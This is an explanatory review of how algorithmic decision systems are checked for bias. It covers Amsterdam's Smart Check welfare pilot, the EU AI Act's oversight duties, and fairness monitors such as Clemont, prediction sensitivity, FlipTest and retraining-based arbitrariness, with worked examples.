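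This could explain why the live results resembled those of the caseworkers. If staff were too quick to confirm suspicions about non-Dutch people, the old process would seem to flag few of them wrongly. A model trained on the same judgements would flag many non-Dutch people, and the experts who re-examined its flags before launch might reject more of those flags. Once ordinary staff resumed reviewing flags, non-Dutch people would again seem to be wrongly flagged less often. This is only a hypothesis, and the experts may have shared the staff's biases. The city could test it by having new reviewers assess the same files with names and nationalities removed.

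The evidence therefore supports the threshold explanation, though chance could still explain the gap between men and women. It counts against a simple change in base rates, but totals for each group are not enough to distinguish among overcorrection, a different mix of applicants and biased labels.

### Why the city stopped

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

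Çapkurt objects that nobody can exclude bias with certainty, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable. The city had not defined acceptable bias for the pilot clearly enough to judge the results. If the team had set a rule in advance, such as stopping if one group's false positive share was reliably more than a fifth higher than another's, it would have known how to interpret them.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, which would have added roughly 3,800 applications at the pilot's pace. Assuming, as before, that half of the flags were wrong, the combined data would have had about an 80% chance of confirming a 22% gap between men and women, if the gap was real. But at the same threshold, the model would have wrongly flagged nearly 500 more people. The city could have avoided most of this harm by having the model score applications in the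 background while caseworkers made the decisions, and having experts check its flags without consequences for applicants, as they did before launch.

The Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, objected to the project regardless of the results and called for an end to it in March 2022. Its members argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed age from the model but continued the project.

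Bias remained after the pilot ended because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, criticised the decision for this reason. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

### What European law asks of such a system

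Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect people. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority advised that public bodies can use risk profiling without a specific law if they meet five conditions, including checking for discrimination beforehand and periodically afterwards, and having a person make a meaningful assessment before the profile has consequences. Çapkurt thinks Smart Check probably complied with Article 22, because staff could decide not to act on a flag, but argues that the authority neglected the separate right to private life in its advice.

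The EU AI Act adds more detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. In the form adopted in 2024, these include systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits. A model like Smart Check would probably count as high-risk even if it only selected applications for a closer look, because the Act's exemption for preparatory tasks does not apply to systems that profile people. A city that built and used its own model would have the duties of both a provider, which develops a system, and a deployer, which uses it.

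Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. Smart Check's training data would have been hard to defend as representative, since it came only from past investigations.

The Act also addresses feedback loops, in which a system's outputs shape its later inputs. Suppose 10% of applications in each of two equally large groups contain errors, and a city investigates 30% of group A but only 10% of group B, choosing at random within each group. It will find errors in 3% of all applications from group A and 1% from group B. If it then treats every uninvestigated application as correct, group A will look three times as risky in its data. Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk of such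 feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after launch. Smart Check did not retrain itself during the pilot, but the bias examination under Article 10 would cover a new version trained on the pilot's results. Investigating a small random sample of unflagged applications would help break the loop.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Amsterdam trained its staff and gave them a checklist for this purpose. One checklist question was whether the model's three most important data points clearly indicated a problem, which may have encouraged staff to follow the model's reasoning instead of forming their own view.

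After launch, Article 26 requires deployers to monitor how the system works and to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Neither article specifies a fairness measure, a tolerance or a minimum number of cases. A city could follow both and still have to decide, as Amsterdam did, whether a gap among 1,582 applications was large enough to matter.

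A monitor may need sensitive data to detect bias. The strictest European rules cover "special categories" such as ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex, age or nationality, so Amsterdam could compare Dutch and non-Dutch applicants without using special-category data. Comparing ethnic groups directly would require such data. Article 10 allows providers of high-risk systems to process it only where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must secure the data, restrict access to it, keep it from other parties and record why they needed it. They must also delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These rules suit a single audit better than a runtime monitor, which needs data on each new applicant's group for as long as it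 runs.

The 2024 text set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these high-risk duties. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would move the start to December 2, 2027 at the latest for systems such as Smart Check. It would also let deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, use special categories of data to look for bias, subject to safeguards. A city planning a similar model should check both points against the current consolidated text of the Act.

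## Clemont: finding similar people who were treated differently

Amsterdam's tests compared groups, so they could not show whether the model had flagged one applicant but passed a similar one. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor called Clemont that looks for such pairs. Clemont stores every decision, and after each new decision it lists all the earlier people who were similar to the new person but received a different result.

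Clemont needs only people's features and the model's decisions, so it can check decisions without access to the model's internals and without waiting for outcomes such as repayments or re-arrests. Some methods are meant to prove before launch that no unfair pair is possible, but they usually fail for neural networks with more than about 1,000 neurons. Clemont avoids this limit by checking only the people who apply.

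### Two thresholds

Clemont checks individual fairness in this form:

$$d_X(x, x') \le \epsilon_X \implies d_Z(M(x), M(x')) \le \delta_Z$$

$M(x)$ is the model's decision about a person with features $x$, $d_X$ is the distance between two people, and $d_Z$ is the distance between their decisions. The operator chooses how close two people must be to count as similar, $\epsilon_X$, and how much their decisions may differ, $\delta_Z$. For a yes-or-no decision, $d_Z$ can be 0 if the decisions match and 1 if they don't. With any $\delta_Z$ below 1, similar people must then get the same decision.

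In their fairness tests, Gupta and colleagues define the distance between two people as the largest difference in any single feature. Suppose a bank rescales three features to run from 0 to 1: income from $0 to $100,000, credit score from 300 to 800, and time in current work from 0 to 20 years. With $\epsilon_X = 0.1$, two applicants are similar if their incomes differ by at most $10,000, their scores by at most 50 points and their time in work by at most two years. Three people apply, and the second is the self-employed woman whose chance of repaying the model put at 55%:

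| Applicant | Group | Income | Credit score | Years in current work | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | $34,000 | 640 | 2 | Approved |
| Second | B | $30,000 | 620 | 1 | Rejected |
| Third | A | $42,000 | 600 | 2 | Approved |

The woman differs from the first applicant by 0.04 in income, 0.04 in credit score and 0.05 in time in work, so the distance between them is 0.05. When the bank rejects her, Clemont reports the first applicant. The third applicant triggers no report. That person is close to the first applicant (0.08), but the bank made the same decision for both. The bank made a different decision for the woman, but she is too far from the third applicant (0.12).

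If she had applied before the first applicant, the report would have come only when the bank approved that person, after rejecting her. An operator must therefore be willing to reopen old cases.

The formula has no term for group membership. For decisions about people, Gupta and colleagues adopt the definition in *Fairify* (2022), which also requires the two people to differ in a protected attribute and leaves that attribute out of the distance between them. If sex, coded as 0 or 1, counted toward the distance, every man would be at least 1 away from every woman, and the monitor would never compare them.

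### Situation testing

An earlier method, situation testing, also compares similar people. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini adapted it from a legal technique that compares pairs of people who differ only in a protected attribute. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) explains that their version finds a person's $k$ nearest neighbours in each group and compares how the two sets were treated. If the bank rejected eight of the woman's ten nearest neighbours in group B but only three of the ten in group A, the difference in rejection rates is 0.5. The method counts her as a victim of discrimination if the difference exceeds a limit the user has set.

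Because the result depends on 20 people, one odd decision hardly affects it. But the method always finds ten neighbours in each group, even if the nearest ones are not very similar to her. Clemont, by contrast, reports only people within the chosen distance, but a single odd decision is enough for a report.

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) looks for the second set of neighbours around the features the woman would have had in group A, which might include a higher income. *Appendix for Counterfactual Situation Testing* shows that this test can find discrimination when counterfactual fairness holds, and can find none when counterfactual fairness fails.

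### Searching the earlier decisions

The simplest search, brute force, compares each new person with everyone before them. With $n$ stored people and $d$ features, this takes up to $n \times d$ comparisons, which is fast enough for most lenders. On a laptop, Clemont took 0.69 milliseconds per person for 48,800 census records with 15 features.

For longer histories, Clemont can use an index. One type, the k-d tree, repeatedly splits the records in two so that a search can skip most of them. With $n$ records and $d$ features, the search time grows roughly in proportion to $n^{1-1/d}$, plus the time to list the matches. For 10 million records, that is about 3,200 steps with two features but 3.4 million with 15, so the tree loses most of its advantage. A second type sorts the records by a single key and skips those whose keys are too far from the new record's. It is quicker to build but doesn't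 support the largest-difference distance.

Most indexes can't add records one at a time, so Clemont puts new records in a buffer, which it searches by brute force, and rebuilds the index whenever the buffer is full. A larger buffer makes rebuilds less frequent but searches slower. If a rebuild takes 10 seconds and checking one buffered record takes a microsecond, the best buffer size is about 4,500 records. Rebuilding the index and searching the buffer then each add about 2.2 milliseconds per decision on average.

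Gupta and colleagues also developed a search that needs no rebuilding. It divides each feature into intervals of width $\epsilon_X$, which places every person in a box. Anyone similar to a new applicant must be in the same box or an adjacent one. With 12 features there can be 531,441 of these boxes, but a binary decision diagram, a compact data structure engineers use to verify hardware, can check them all together. If the boxes are empty, the search ends. If only the applicant's own box is occupied, everyone in it is close enough to count as similar. Otherwise, the monitor checks the people in these boxes one by one, because two people in adjacent boxes may be up to two interval widths apart. In the worst case, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to describe a box, though it is usually far lower in practice.

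The search can also run in parallel. Two people are close under the largest-difference distance only if they are close in every feature, so each processor can check some of the features and the monitor keeps the people who pass every check. On images with 150,500 features, 16 threads cut the k-d tree's time from 7.73 seconds to 0.62, but brute force was still faster at 0.26 seconds.

To test a long stream, Gupta and colleagues ran the monitors on 10.5 million physics records with invented decisions. The decision diagram was the fastest method with 12 features and a large $\epsilon_X$. Brute force performed reasonably well throughout, although by the end it was comparing each new record with 10.5 million others. A bank with 5,000 applications a year would take 2,100 years to accumulate that many records, so it has little need for a faster method. But Instagram generates that many moderation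 records in two days.

### How often Clemont found a pair

Gupta and colleagues ran Clemont on three datasets with $\epsilon_X = 0.16$. They took the models from two earlier papers, one by Ruoss and colleagues and one by Khedr and Shoukry, each of which had trained ordinary models and others designed to be individually fair. The violation rate is the share of people for whom the monitor found at least one similar earlier person with a different result. Gupta and colleagues report these rates:

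| Dataset | People | Ruoss: ordinary | Ruoss: fairness-trained | Khedr: ordinary | Khedr: fairness-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Adult (census income) | 48,800 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 2.5% |
| COMPAS | 6,200 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 55.4% | 40.6% |

Fairness training lowered the violation rate wherever it was above zero, but the choice of model made a bigger difference. On the COMPAS data, the ordinary model from Ruoss and colleagues had far fewer violations than Khedr and Shoukry's fairness-trained one. The paper doesn't explain why. The ordinary model may have given nearly everyone the same prediction, and a model that gives everyone the same prediction can't produce a violation. Readers therefore need the model's accuracy to interpret its violation rate, but the paper doesn't report it.

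The rates for different datasets can't be compared either, because a longer history gives each new person more potential matches. If any two people have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being similar and getting different results, the violation rate will be about 5% over the first 1,000 decisions and 37% over the first 10,000, even though the model hasn't changed. An operator who saw the rate rise over a year might wrongly conclude that the model was getting worse.

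### What a reported pair proves

One pair reported by Clemont is enough to prove that the model broke the rule the operator set, whereas the loan monitors made statistical estimates and needed hundreds of decisions to rule out chance. The proof assumes that the same model made both decisions in the pair. If the bank retrained its model between the two applications, the decisions came from different models, and retraining alone can change the decision for someone near the cut-off.

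However, a model can break the rule without using group membership. Suppose the bank's model estimated the first applicant's chance of repaying at 61% and the woman's at 55%, with the cut-off at 60%. She had a slightly lower income, a lower credit score and less time in work, which could account for the whole difference. Any yes-or-no model that approves some people and rejects others has to draw a line somewhere, and if enough people apply, some similar applicants will be on opposite sides of it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that class boundaries are a problem for rules that cover every possible input, but say their version is unaffected if nobody near the boundary applies. A busy bank, however, will have applicants near the boundary.

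This effect can be large. For example, suppose a model uses one feature, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and approves everyone above 0.5. With $\epsilon_X = 0.16$, everyone between 0.34 and 0.66 will eventually have a similar person on the other side of the cutoff. The monitor would then report 32% of new applicants, although the model does not use group membership. The 23% and 55% rates in the table may therefore include many such pairs.

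Counting which group is rejected more often doesn't show whether the model is biased. Suppose that among applicants near the cut-off, 80% of group B but only 50% of group A are just below it. In mixed pairs with different decisions, the person from group B is rejected four times as often as the person from group A ($0.8 \times 0.5$ against $0.2 \times 0.5$), even if the model applies the same rule to everyone.

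Comparing the model's estimates instead of its decisions would help, and the definition allows this with small changes. If $\delta_Z$ is 10 percentage points, the monitor ignores a pair with estimates of 61% and 55% but reports a pair with estimates of 75% and 40%. A reviewer can also check whether the rejected person was at least as strong as the accepted one on every relevant feature. If so, a sensible cut-off can't explain the result. With access to the model, the bank could rerun the woman's application with only her group changed.

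### Choosing the distance

Clemont's search is exact, but the meaning of its reports depends on the distance. If the distance leaves out a relevant feature, such as existing debts, the monitor will report pairs that the bank had good reason to treat differently. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023), which describes another monitor for individual fairness, argues that a person has to review the alerts because unequal treatment is discrimination only when nothing justifies it.

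Adding a feature to the distance measure can hide discrimination. Suppose a bank rejects everyone in group B, and the two groups live in different postcodes. If the distance includes postcode, nobody in group B is close to anyone in group A, and Clemont finds nothing, although a simple comparison of approval rates would expose the discrimination. The 2015 survey describes the same flaw in consistency, a measure that compares people with their nearest neighbours from any group. This measure can show no discrimination even when every Black resident is rejected and every white resident is accepted.

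Whether two applicants count as similar also depends on how the distance combines features. An applicant who is worse than another by 0.15 on each of 15 features is clearly a weaker candidate, but Clemont treats the two as similar when $\epsilon_X = 0.16$ because it uses only the largest difference on any one feature, which is 0.15. The straight-line distance between them is 0.58, well above that threshold.

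One alternative is to learn the distance from data. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes an algorithm by Lenders and Calders that learns how much weight each feature should have. But if the data records past discrimination, the algorithm might learn to treat a proxy as a relevant difference. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) instead relies on human auditors who point out pairs they consider unfair, and combines the views of any number of them. This requires no formula, but the auditors may share the biases they are supposed to detect. Whichever method a bank chooses, it should settle the distance before it sees any reports, because otherwise it could hide an embarrassing pair by adding a feature that makes the two people count as less similar.

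### When Clemont finds nothing

A model can be unfair even if the monitor has reported no violations. Gupta and colleagues prove this by taking a model with no violations so far and changing its decisions on two similar people who have never applied, so that the decisions differ. The record of past decisions stays the same, but the new model is unfair.

A clean record is less reassuring when the applicant's features are rare. If one in 2,000 applicants resembles her, the chance that none of the last 5,000 did is about 8%. If only one in 50,000 does, the chance is about 90%. Members of small groups are more likely to have few similar applicants when their work, housing or credit history differs from the majority's. If their features were distributed like everyone else's, they would have plenty of similar people in the larger group.

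*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* objects to comparing only real applicants because the result depends on whether a suitable person happened to apply. Its monitor creates hypothetical applicants by changing the real applicant's features step by step. It runs each version through the model and searches for the one that makes the treatment appear most unfair. When time runs out, it returns the worst case found, even if that case is within the permitted limit. This could help an applicant with no similar real applicants to compare against, but it requires permission to query the model. Some of the hypothetical applicants may also be implausible, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job, and a reviewer has to dismiss those cases.

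### The cost to privacy

Clemont also has to store far more personal data than a monitor of group rates. The COMPAS monitor could add each person to a total and delete the record, but Clemont has to keep every applicant's features and decision for as long as it might compare them with a new applicant's.

Deleting old records reduces the risk but also makes finding a match less likely. Suppose one in 2,000 people resembles an applicant. If the bank receives 5,000 applications a year, a year of records has a 92% chance of containing at least one similar person, but three months of records has only a 46% chance. The reports are also sensitive, because the bank would have to describe the finances of the applicant it approved to explain to the woman why her case deserves another look.

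## Prediction sensitivity: checking each decision for dependence on group

*Prediction Sensitivity* (Maughan, Ngong and Near, 2022) describes a method that scores each decision. The score is meant to show whether the model would have treated the person differently if they had belonged to another group. Unlike Clemont, the method needs neither a similar applicant nor a store of old applications.

### Two models and two gradients

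The monitor uses two models. Model F is the bank's own model, which estimates an applicant's chance of repaying. Model A is a second model, which the bank trains to predict an applicant's group from the same features. The gradient of a model is a list of numbers, one per feature, for how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly. For each feature, the monitor multiplies the two models' gradients, ignoring plus and minus signs, and adds up the results:

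$$PS(x) = \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial A}{\partial x_i}\right| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A feature adds much to the score only if it both reveals the group and affects the decision, as a postcode might. An earlier version, in *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning* (Maughan and Near, 2020), used only F's gradient for the protected attribute, so it did not account for proxies. When Maughan and Near calculated the gradient for every feature in a census dataset, family relationship had the highest average, which they suspected was because it was a proxy for gender.

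The bank needs to know people's groups to train A, but not to score new applicants. Before launch, the bank stores the average score on a test set as a baseline. After launch, the monitor raises an alarm when a score is much higher than the baseline. The operator has to decide what counts as "much higher". Maughan and Near warn that scores from different models are not comparable, so each retrained model needs a new baseline.

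Maughan and colleagues advise against using a prediction that sets off the alarm. Instead, the bank should pass the case to an expert or use a default decision. It can also check which features contributed most to the score, and collect more data on similar people in case the training data included too few of them.

### Tests against a fairer model

Nobody can observe what a real applicant's result would have been in another group. Maughan and colleagues therefore trained a second, fairer version of F and treated any disagreement between the two as a sign that group had changed the decision. They then checked whether the score was higher for people on whom the versions disagreed.

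The first test used artificial data. The fair model learned from data in which sex was random. The biased model learned from data in which people with a good outcome had a 25% chance of being women, and people with a bad outcome had a 75% chance. Over 30 runs, the scores separated the two sets of people well, and better than in later tests on real data.

For the real data, they copied each person's record in the training set, switched the sex or race in the copy but kept the outcome, and trained the fair version on the doubled set. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person on whom the versions disagree has a higher score than a randomly chosen person on whom they agree. Guessing would give 50%.

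| Dataset and attribute | AUC after 10 rounds of training | AUC after 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income), sex | 59.3% | 69.9% |
| Adult, race | 60.4% | 66.3% |
| COMPAS, sex | 79.4% | 77.5% |
| COMPAS, race | 78.0% | 75.1% |

An AUC of 70% would make the monitor's alarms unreliable. Suppose a person's group changed 50 of 1,000 decisions, and the operator accepts false alarms on 10% of the other 950. If the scores in each set follow bell curves of equal width, the monitor would catch about 15 of the 50 and raise 95 false alarms.

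The comparison may be wrong because the copies had a different sex but the same job category, so the "fair" version could still discriminate through jobs. Maughan and colleagues point out that the score could be right in such cases. Two models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to group. *Towards Auditability for Fairness in Deep Learning* (Ngong, Maughan and Near, 2020) describes an earlier experiment that compared an ordinary model with one trained to be fair. The two disagreed on 16% of the Adult cases and 31% of the COMPAS cases. It seems unlikely that race or sex alone decided nearly a third of the COMPAS predictions, and Ngong and colleagues call labels based on these disagreements a crude approximation. They also tried taking the highest score among slightly altered copies of each person, which made little difference.

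### When both models are logistic

Maughan and colleagues do not work out their formula for a simple pair of models, but the calculation is short. A logistic model adds up the weighted features to get a raw score, then uses an S-shaped curve to squash it into a probability. The curve is steepest at 50% and almost flat near 0% and 100%. If $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$ in F and $v_i$ its weight in A, the gradients are

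$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = F(1-F)\,w_i \qquad \frac{\partial A}{\partial x_i} = A(1-A)\,v_i$$

and therefore

$$PS(x) = F(1-F) \times A(1-A) \times \sum_i |w_i v_i|.$$

Suppose the sum is 1.2 and A gives an applicant a 50% chance of being in group B. If F is 0.5, the score is 0.075, the highest possible with these two models. If F is 0.95, the score is only about 0.014.

The sum is the same for every applicant because the weights are the same. Doubling it would double both the baseline and everyone's score, leaving the alarms unchanged. In the logistic case, the monitor therefore flags the people for whom the two models' predictions are least certain, regardless of how much F relies on group.

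The factor $F(1-F)$ is partly defensible, since a small change is more likely to reverse a decision near the cut-off. But the factor is always largest at 50%, even when the cut-off is elsewhere. If a bank approves only applicants who score above 90%, an applicant at 89% has a factor of 0.10, while one at 50%, far below the cut-off, has a factor of 0.25.

The factor $A(1-A)$ is harder to defend because it approaches zero when the features make an applicant's group obvious, which is when a model can most easily discriminate. Suppose A correctly predicts with 99% confidence that the self-employed woman belongs to group B, and F would have estimated her chance of repaying at 70% instead of 55% if she had been in group A. With the cut-off at 60%, she was refused the loan because of her group. But her score is 0.003, about a twenty-fifth of the maximum.

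This is a counterexample to a claim by Maughan and colleagues that the method will not produce false negatives as long as A correctly captures the correlations with group. They also require the gradients to be informative, which they expect when the gradients are smooth. The logistic curve is smooth, but its gradient is tiny wherever A is confident. The same two factors appear in the neural networks they tested. Those networks also end in an S-shaped curve, but their weights can differ between applicants.

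The factor $F(1-F)$ is also a reason to doubt the experimental results. It tends to make the score highest near the cut-off, where two versions of a model are also most likely to disagree, so some of the AUC may come from closeness to the cut-off. Maughan and colleagues did not test closeness by itself. Barach (2026) did, for a different method, in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, and closeness alone reached an AUC of 88% on the Adult data. That is higher than any result in the table above, although the comparison is not direct because the models and the definition of a changed decision were different.

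Some variants remove the factor $A(1-A)$. *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity* (Krishna, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) rescales A's gradient so that its parts add up to 1, which cancels the factor in the logistic case. *Continual Audit of Individual Fairness in Deployed Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity* (Maughan, Ngong and Near) replaces A's gradient with weights from a measure of how similar two people are. Someone has to choose that measure, as with Clemont.

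Taking the gradients of the raw scores would remove both factors. But with two logistic models, that would leave only the sum, so the monitor would give every applicant the same score. With neural networks it could rank applicants, but perhaps badly, because it would ignore the cut-off. Barach tried another measure that ignores the cut-off, the share of a decision's total feature contributions that came from group features. Its AUC for finding decisions that an applicant's group had changed was 26.5%, much worse than guessing.

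Raw scores would be better for comparing the effect of group with the distance to the cut-off. On the raw scale, the woman is 0.20 short of the cut-off, and being in group A would have added 0.65, so she would have passed if she had been in group A. But a gradient does not provide the 0.65, so the bank would have to work out how her features would differ if she had been in that group.

### False alarms from harmless correlations

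Model A learns any feature that correlates with group, including those a lender has good reason to use. If men earn more than women on average, income adds to every applicant's sensitivity score. Maughan and colleagues acknowledge that such correlations can cause false alarms.

Ignoring the signs makes this worse. Suppose people in group B have lower incomes but have spent longer in their jobs, and F rewards both higher income and longer time in a job. If each feature adds 0.6 to the sum, the total is 1.2, even though the two effects may cancel out. The score also has no direction, so an alarm about someone the model favoured because of their group looks the same as one about someone it harmed.

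The sum also depends on the units of each feature. Measuring income in tens of thousands of dollars instead of thousands makes both of its weights ten times as large, and its part of the sum a hundred times as large. The operator therefore has to put all features on a common scale first.

A bank could prevent some false alarms by deciding in advance which correlations matter. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for this, written while working at the lending company Upstart. It flags a feature as a proxy if a group's share of the people within some range of its values reaches

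$$T = \frac{k\pi}{1-\pi+k\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the group's share of all applicants and $k$ is the strength of evidence the operator requires. If the group makes up 10% of applicants and $k$ is 5, the threshold is 36%. Credit scores differ between groups, but lenders treat them as acceptable, so Sharma suggests using the $k$ of such features as a reference point. A bank could then leave features below the threshold out of the sum. The test also flags values that give a person's group away, where $A(1-A)$ makes prediction sensitivity smallest.

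Skewed training data can weaken the monitor as well as the model. Krishna and colleagues used a version of the score on a model that guesses people's occupations from their biographies. They asked crowd workers to judge whether each of 900 wrong guesses showed gender bias. The best version of the score correlated at 0.44 with these judgements, compared with 0.33 for a simpler test that swaps words such as "she" and "he". But when they trained A on half as many women, the correlation fell to 0.26. A monitor may therefore work worst for a group that the training data under-represents.

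Only someone with access to the internals of both models can calculate the score, so journalists can't use it to investigate a company. In a plain-language summary of the method, Ngong, Maughan and Near (2022) concede that companies may have little incentive to use it. Some models also have no useful gradient. For example, Amsterdam's Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, whose output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

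### Running a changed applicant through the model

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) compares the model's decisions on matched people before launch, instead of using gradients. It pairs each woman in a dataset with a man so that the total difference between partners is as small as possible, a technique called optimal transport. Suppose three women have 2, 5 and 9 years of experience, and three men have 4, 7 and 11. The best matching pairs them in that order. An employer who hires everyone with at least six years of experience would reject the woman with five but hire her partner, who has seven.

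She then belongs to the "flipset", the people whose partners receive a different decision. FlipTest also ranks the features on which these people differ most from their partners, and here experience would rank first. Someone still has to judge whether having two years less experience justifies the rejection. Black and colleagues stress that a person in the flipset is not necessarily a victim of discrimination.

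The flipset can reveal unfairness even when hiring rates are equal. In a simulated example, the women who did better than their partners had much longer hair than the women who did worse, which suggested that the model penalised women with short hair.

FlipTest needs only the model's outputs, not its internals. Black and colleagues train a neural network to generate partners for people outside the dataset. A bank could in principle use this network on each new applicant after launch, but unlike with prediction sensitivity, the bank would need to know the applicant's group.

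Barach's monitor, the AI Bias Firewall, can check decisions as a system makes them. It runs the model twice on each applicant, once with their actual features and once with the group features set to those of the favoured group. If the decision changes, the case can go to a person before a rejection becomes final. Barach tested this on a model trained on the Adult data with sex, race and age group among its inputs. The decision changed for 8.0% of people, including 0.9% whom the model had rejected but would have accepted with the favoured group's features.

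The size of the change in a person's score predicted, with an AUC of 96%, whether their decision changed. This prediction is unnecessary because the two runs already show whether the decision changed. A reviewer could find every wrongly rejected person by reading only the 0.9% of cases in which it did. Ranking cases by the size of the change, as Barach did, meant reading 34% of them to find four-fifths of the wrongly rejected people.

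The remaining 7.1% were people whom the model had accepted but would otherwise have rejected. This is odd, because treating everyone as a member of the favoured group should raise their scores or leave them unchanged. The experiment may have used the wrong age group as the favoured one, or set the features to an average instead.

The firewall also misses proxies that nobody has listed. Correcting every flagged decision raised women's acceptance rate from 8% to 45% of men's, still well below the 80% that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features such as education and working hours, which the monitor treats as legitimate.

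Developers can also look for such cases before any real person applies. *FairLint-DL* (2026) uses gradients to search for invented applicants whose predictions become most uncertain when their protected attributes vary.

### Does it make sense to change someone's group?

These methods all depend on some idea of what the same applicant would be like in another group. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which introduced the concept, uses a causal model to work this out. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, a local man with an income of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If being local adds 0.2 to a person's income, Bob would have earned 0.7 as an immigrant, and a fair model must treat both versions of him alike. If nationality does not affect income, the immigrant Bob would also earn 0.9. A model could therefore pass the fairness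 test under one causal diagram and fail it under the other.

With ten variables there are about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ possible causal diagrams. Valério and colleagues repeat the audit with many diagrams that fit the data and report how much the results vary. In a simulation with a logistic model, the typical spread in a person's counterfactual score was about 11 percentage points. It fell to about 2 once they ruled out diagrams in which other features affected group membership. Prediction sensitivity avoids the choice of diagram by using correlations, but it can't distinguish a feature that group membership affects from one that is only correlated with it.

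Other critics reject the causal approach itself. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) argues that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. Suppose a society expects women to interrupt their careers to raise children. A career break then means something different for a man than for a woman, so a man with the same break is not the same applicant with only the sex changed. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone also has to choose which imaginary worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the real world.

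Changing only the group field can also create records of people who don't exist. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use German credit data that includes no single women seeking car loans, so changing the sex of a single man who wants one produces an applicant unlike anyone in the data. They prove that, when other features can reveal group in this way, two models can make the same decision about every real person even though only one fails the test of changing the group field.

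Sonna and Grastien instead look for a minimal set of features that guarantees the decision, and check whether everyone with those features belongs to one group. In their example, the model approves a man partly because he is single and wants a car. In the data, only men fit that description, so they classify the decision as biased. But single women do buy cars, so this result depends on a gap in the data as well as on the model.

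Counterfactual fairness may also add less to group rates than it seems to. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes Rosenblatt and Witter's result that any model that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and any model that satisfies demographic parity can be modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. The thesis concludes that the two are equivalent. A monitor still can't substitute one for the other, because an unmodified model with equal group rates can apply different rules to individuals, as in Ferrara's example.

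Barach avoids much of this dispute by asking only whether the model's own use of certain inputs changed a decision. The bank can answer that by running the model again. But the answer leaves out any effect that belonging to group B had on the woman's income or career before she applied.

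## Retrained models: telling bias from uncertainty

The AI Bias Firewall changes an applicant's data and runs the same model again. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) instead leaves the applicant's data unchanged and retrains the model on slightly different training data. If a small change in the training data reverses a decision, that decision depended partly on which records the developer happened to collect. A person rejected for this reason might suspect discrimination, and the same instability can create disparities between groups.

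### How often 101 models agree

Cooper and colleagues set some records aside for testing. They then drew $n$ records at random from the remaining $n$, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some records appeared several times and about 37% did not appear at all. They trained a model on this sample, repeated the process until they had 101 models, and used every model to make a prediction for each person in the test set.

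If $B_0$ of the $B$ models predict one outcome for a person and $B_1$ predict the other, the person's self-consistency is

$$1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

Self-consistency is the share of all pairs of models that agree about a person. With 101 models there are 5,050 pairs. If 50 models approve an applicant and 51 reject her, 2,550 pairs disagree and her self-consistency is 0.495, the lowest possible. If 10 approve her and 91 reject her, 910 pairs disagree and her self-consistency is 0.82. If all the models give the same answer, it is 1.

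A bank could calculate this for each new applicant as part of a runtime monitor. It would not need to know the applicant's group or wait for repayment, but it would need the original training data and would have to run 101 models instead of one. The models in these experiments were small, and Cooper and colleagues trained several million of them in about ten hours of computing time. A bank with a large neural network would need far more.

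### COMPAS and Old Adult

On the COMPAS data, Cooper and colleagues trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. These were their own models, not the commercial tool. About half of the test defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, it was close to 0.5, so the prediction depended almost entirely on which model someone picked. Self-consistency had almost the same distribution for white and non-white defendants.

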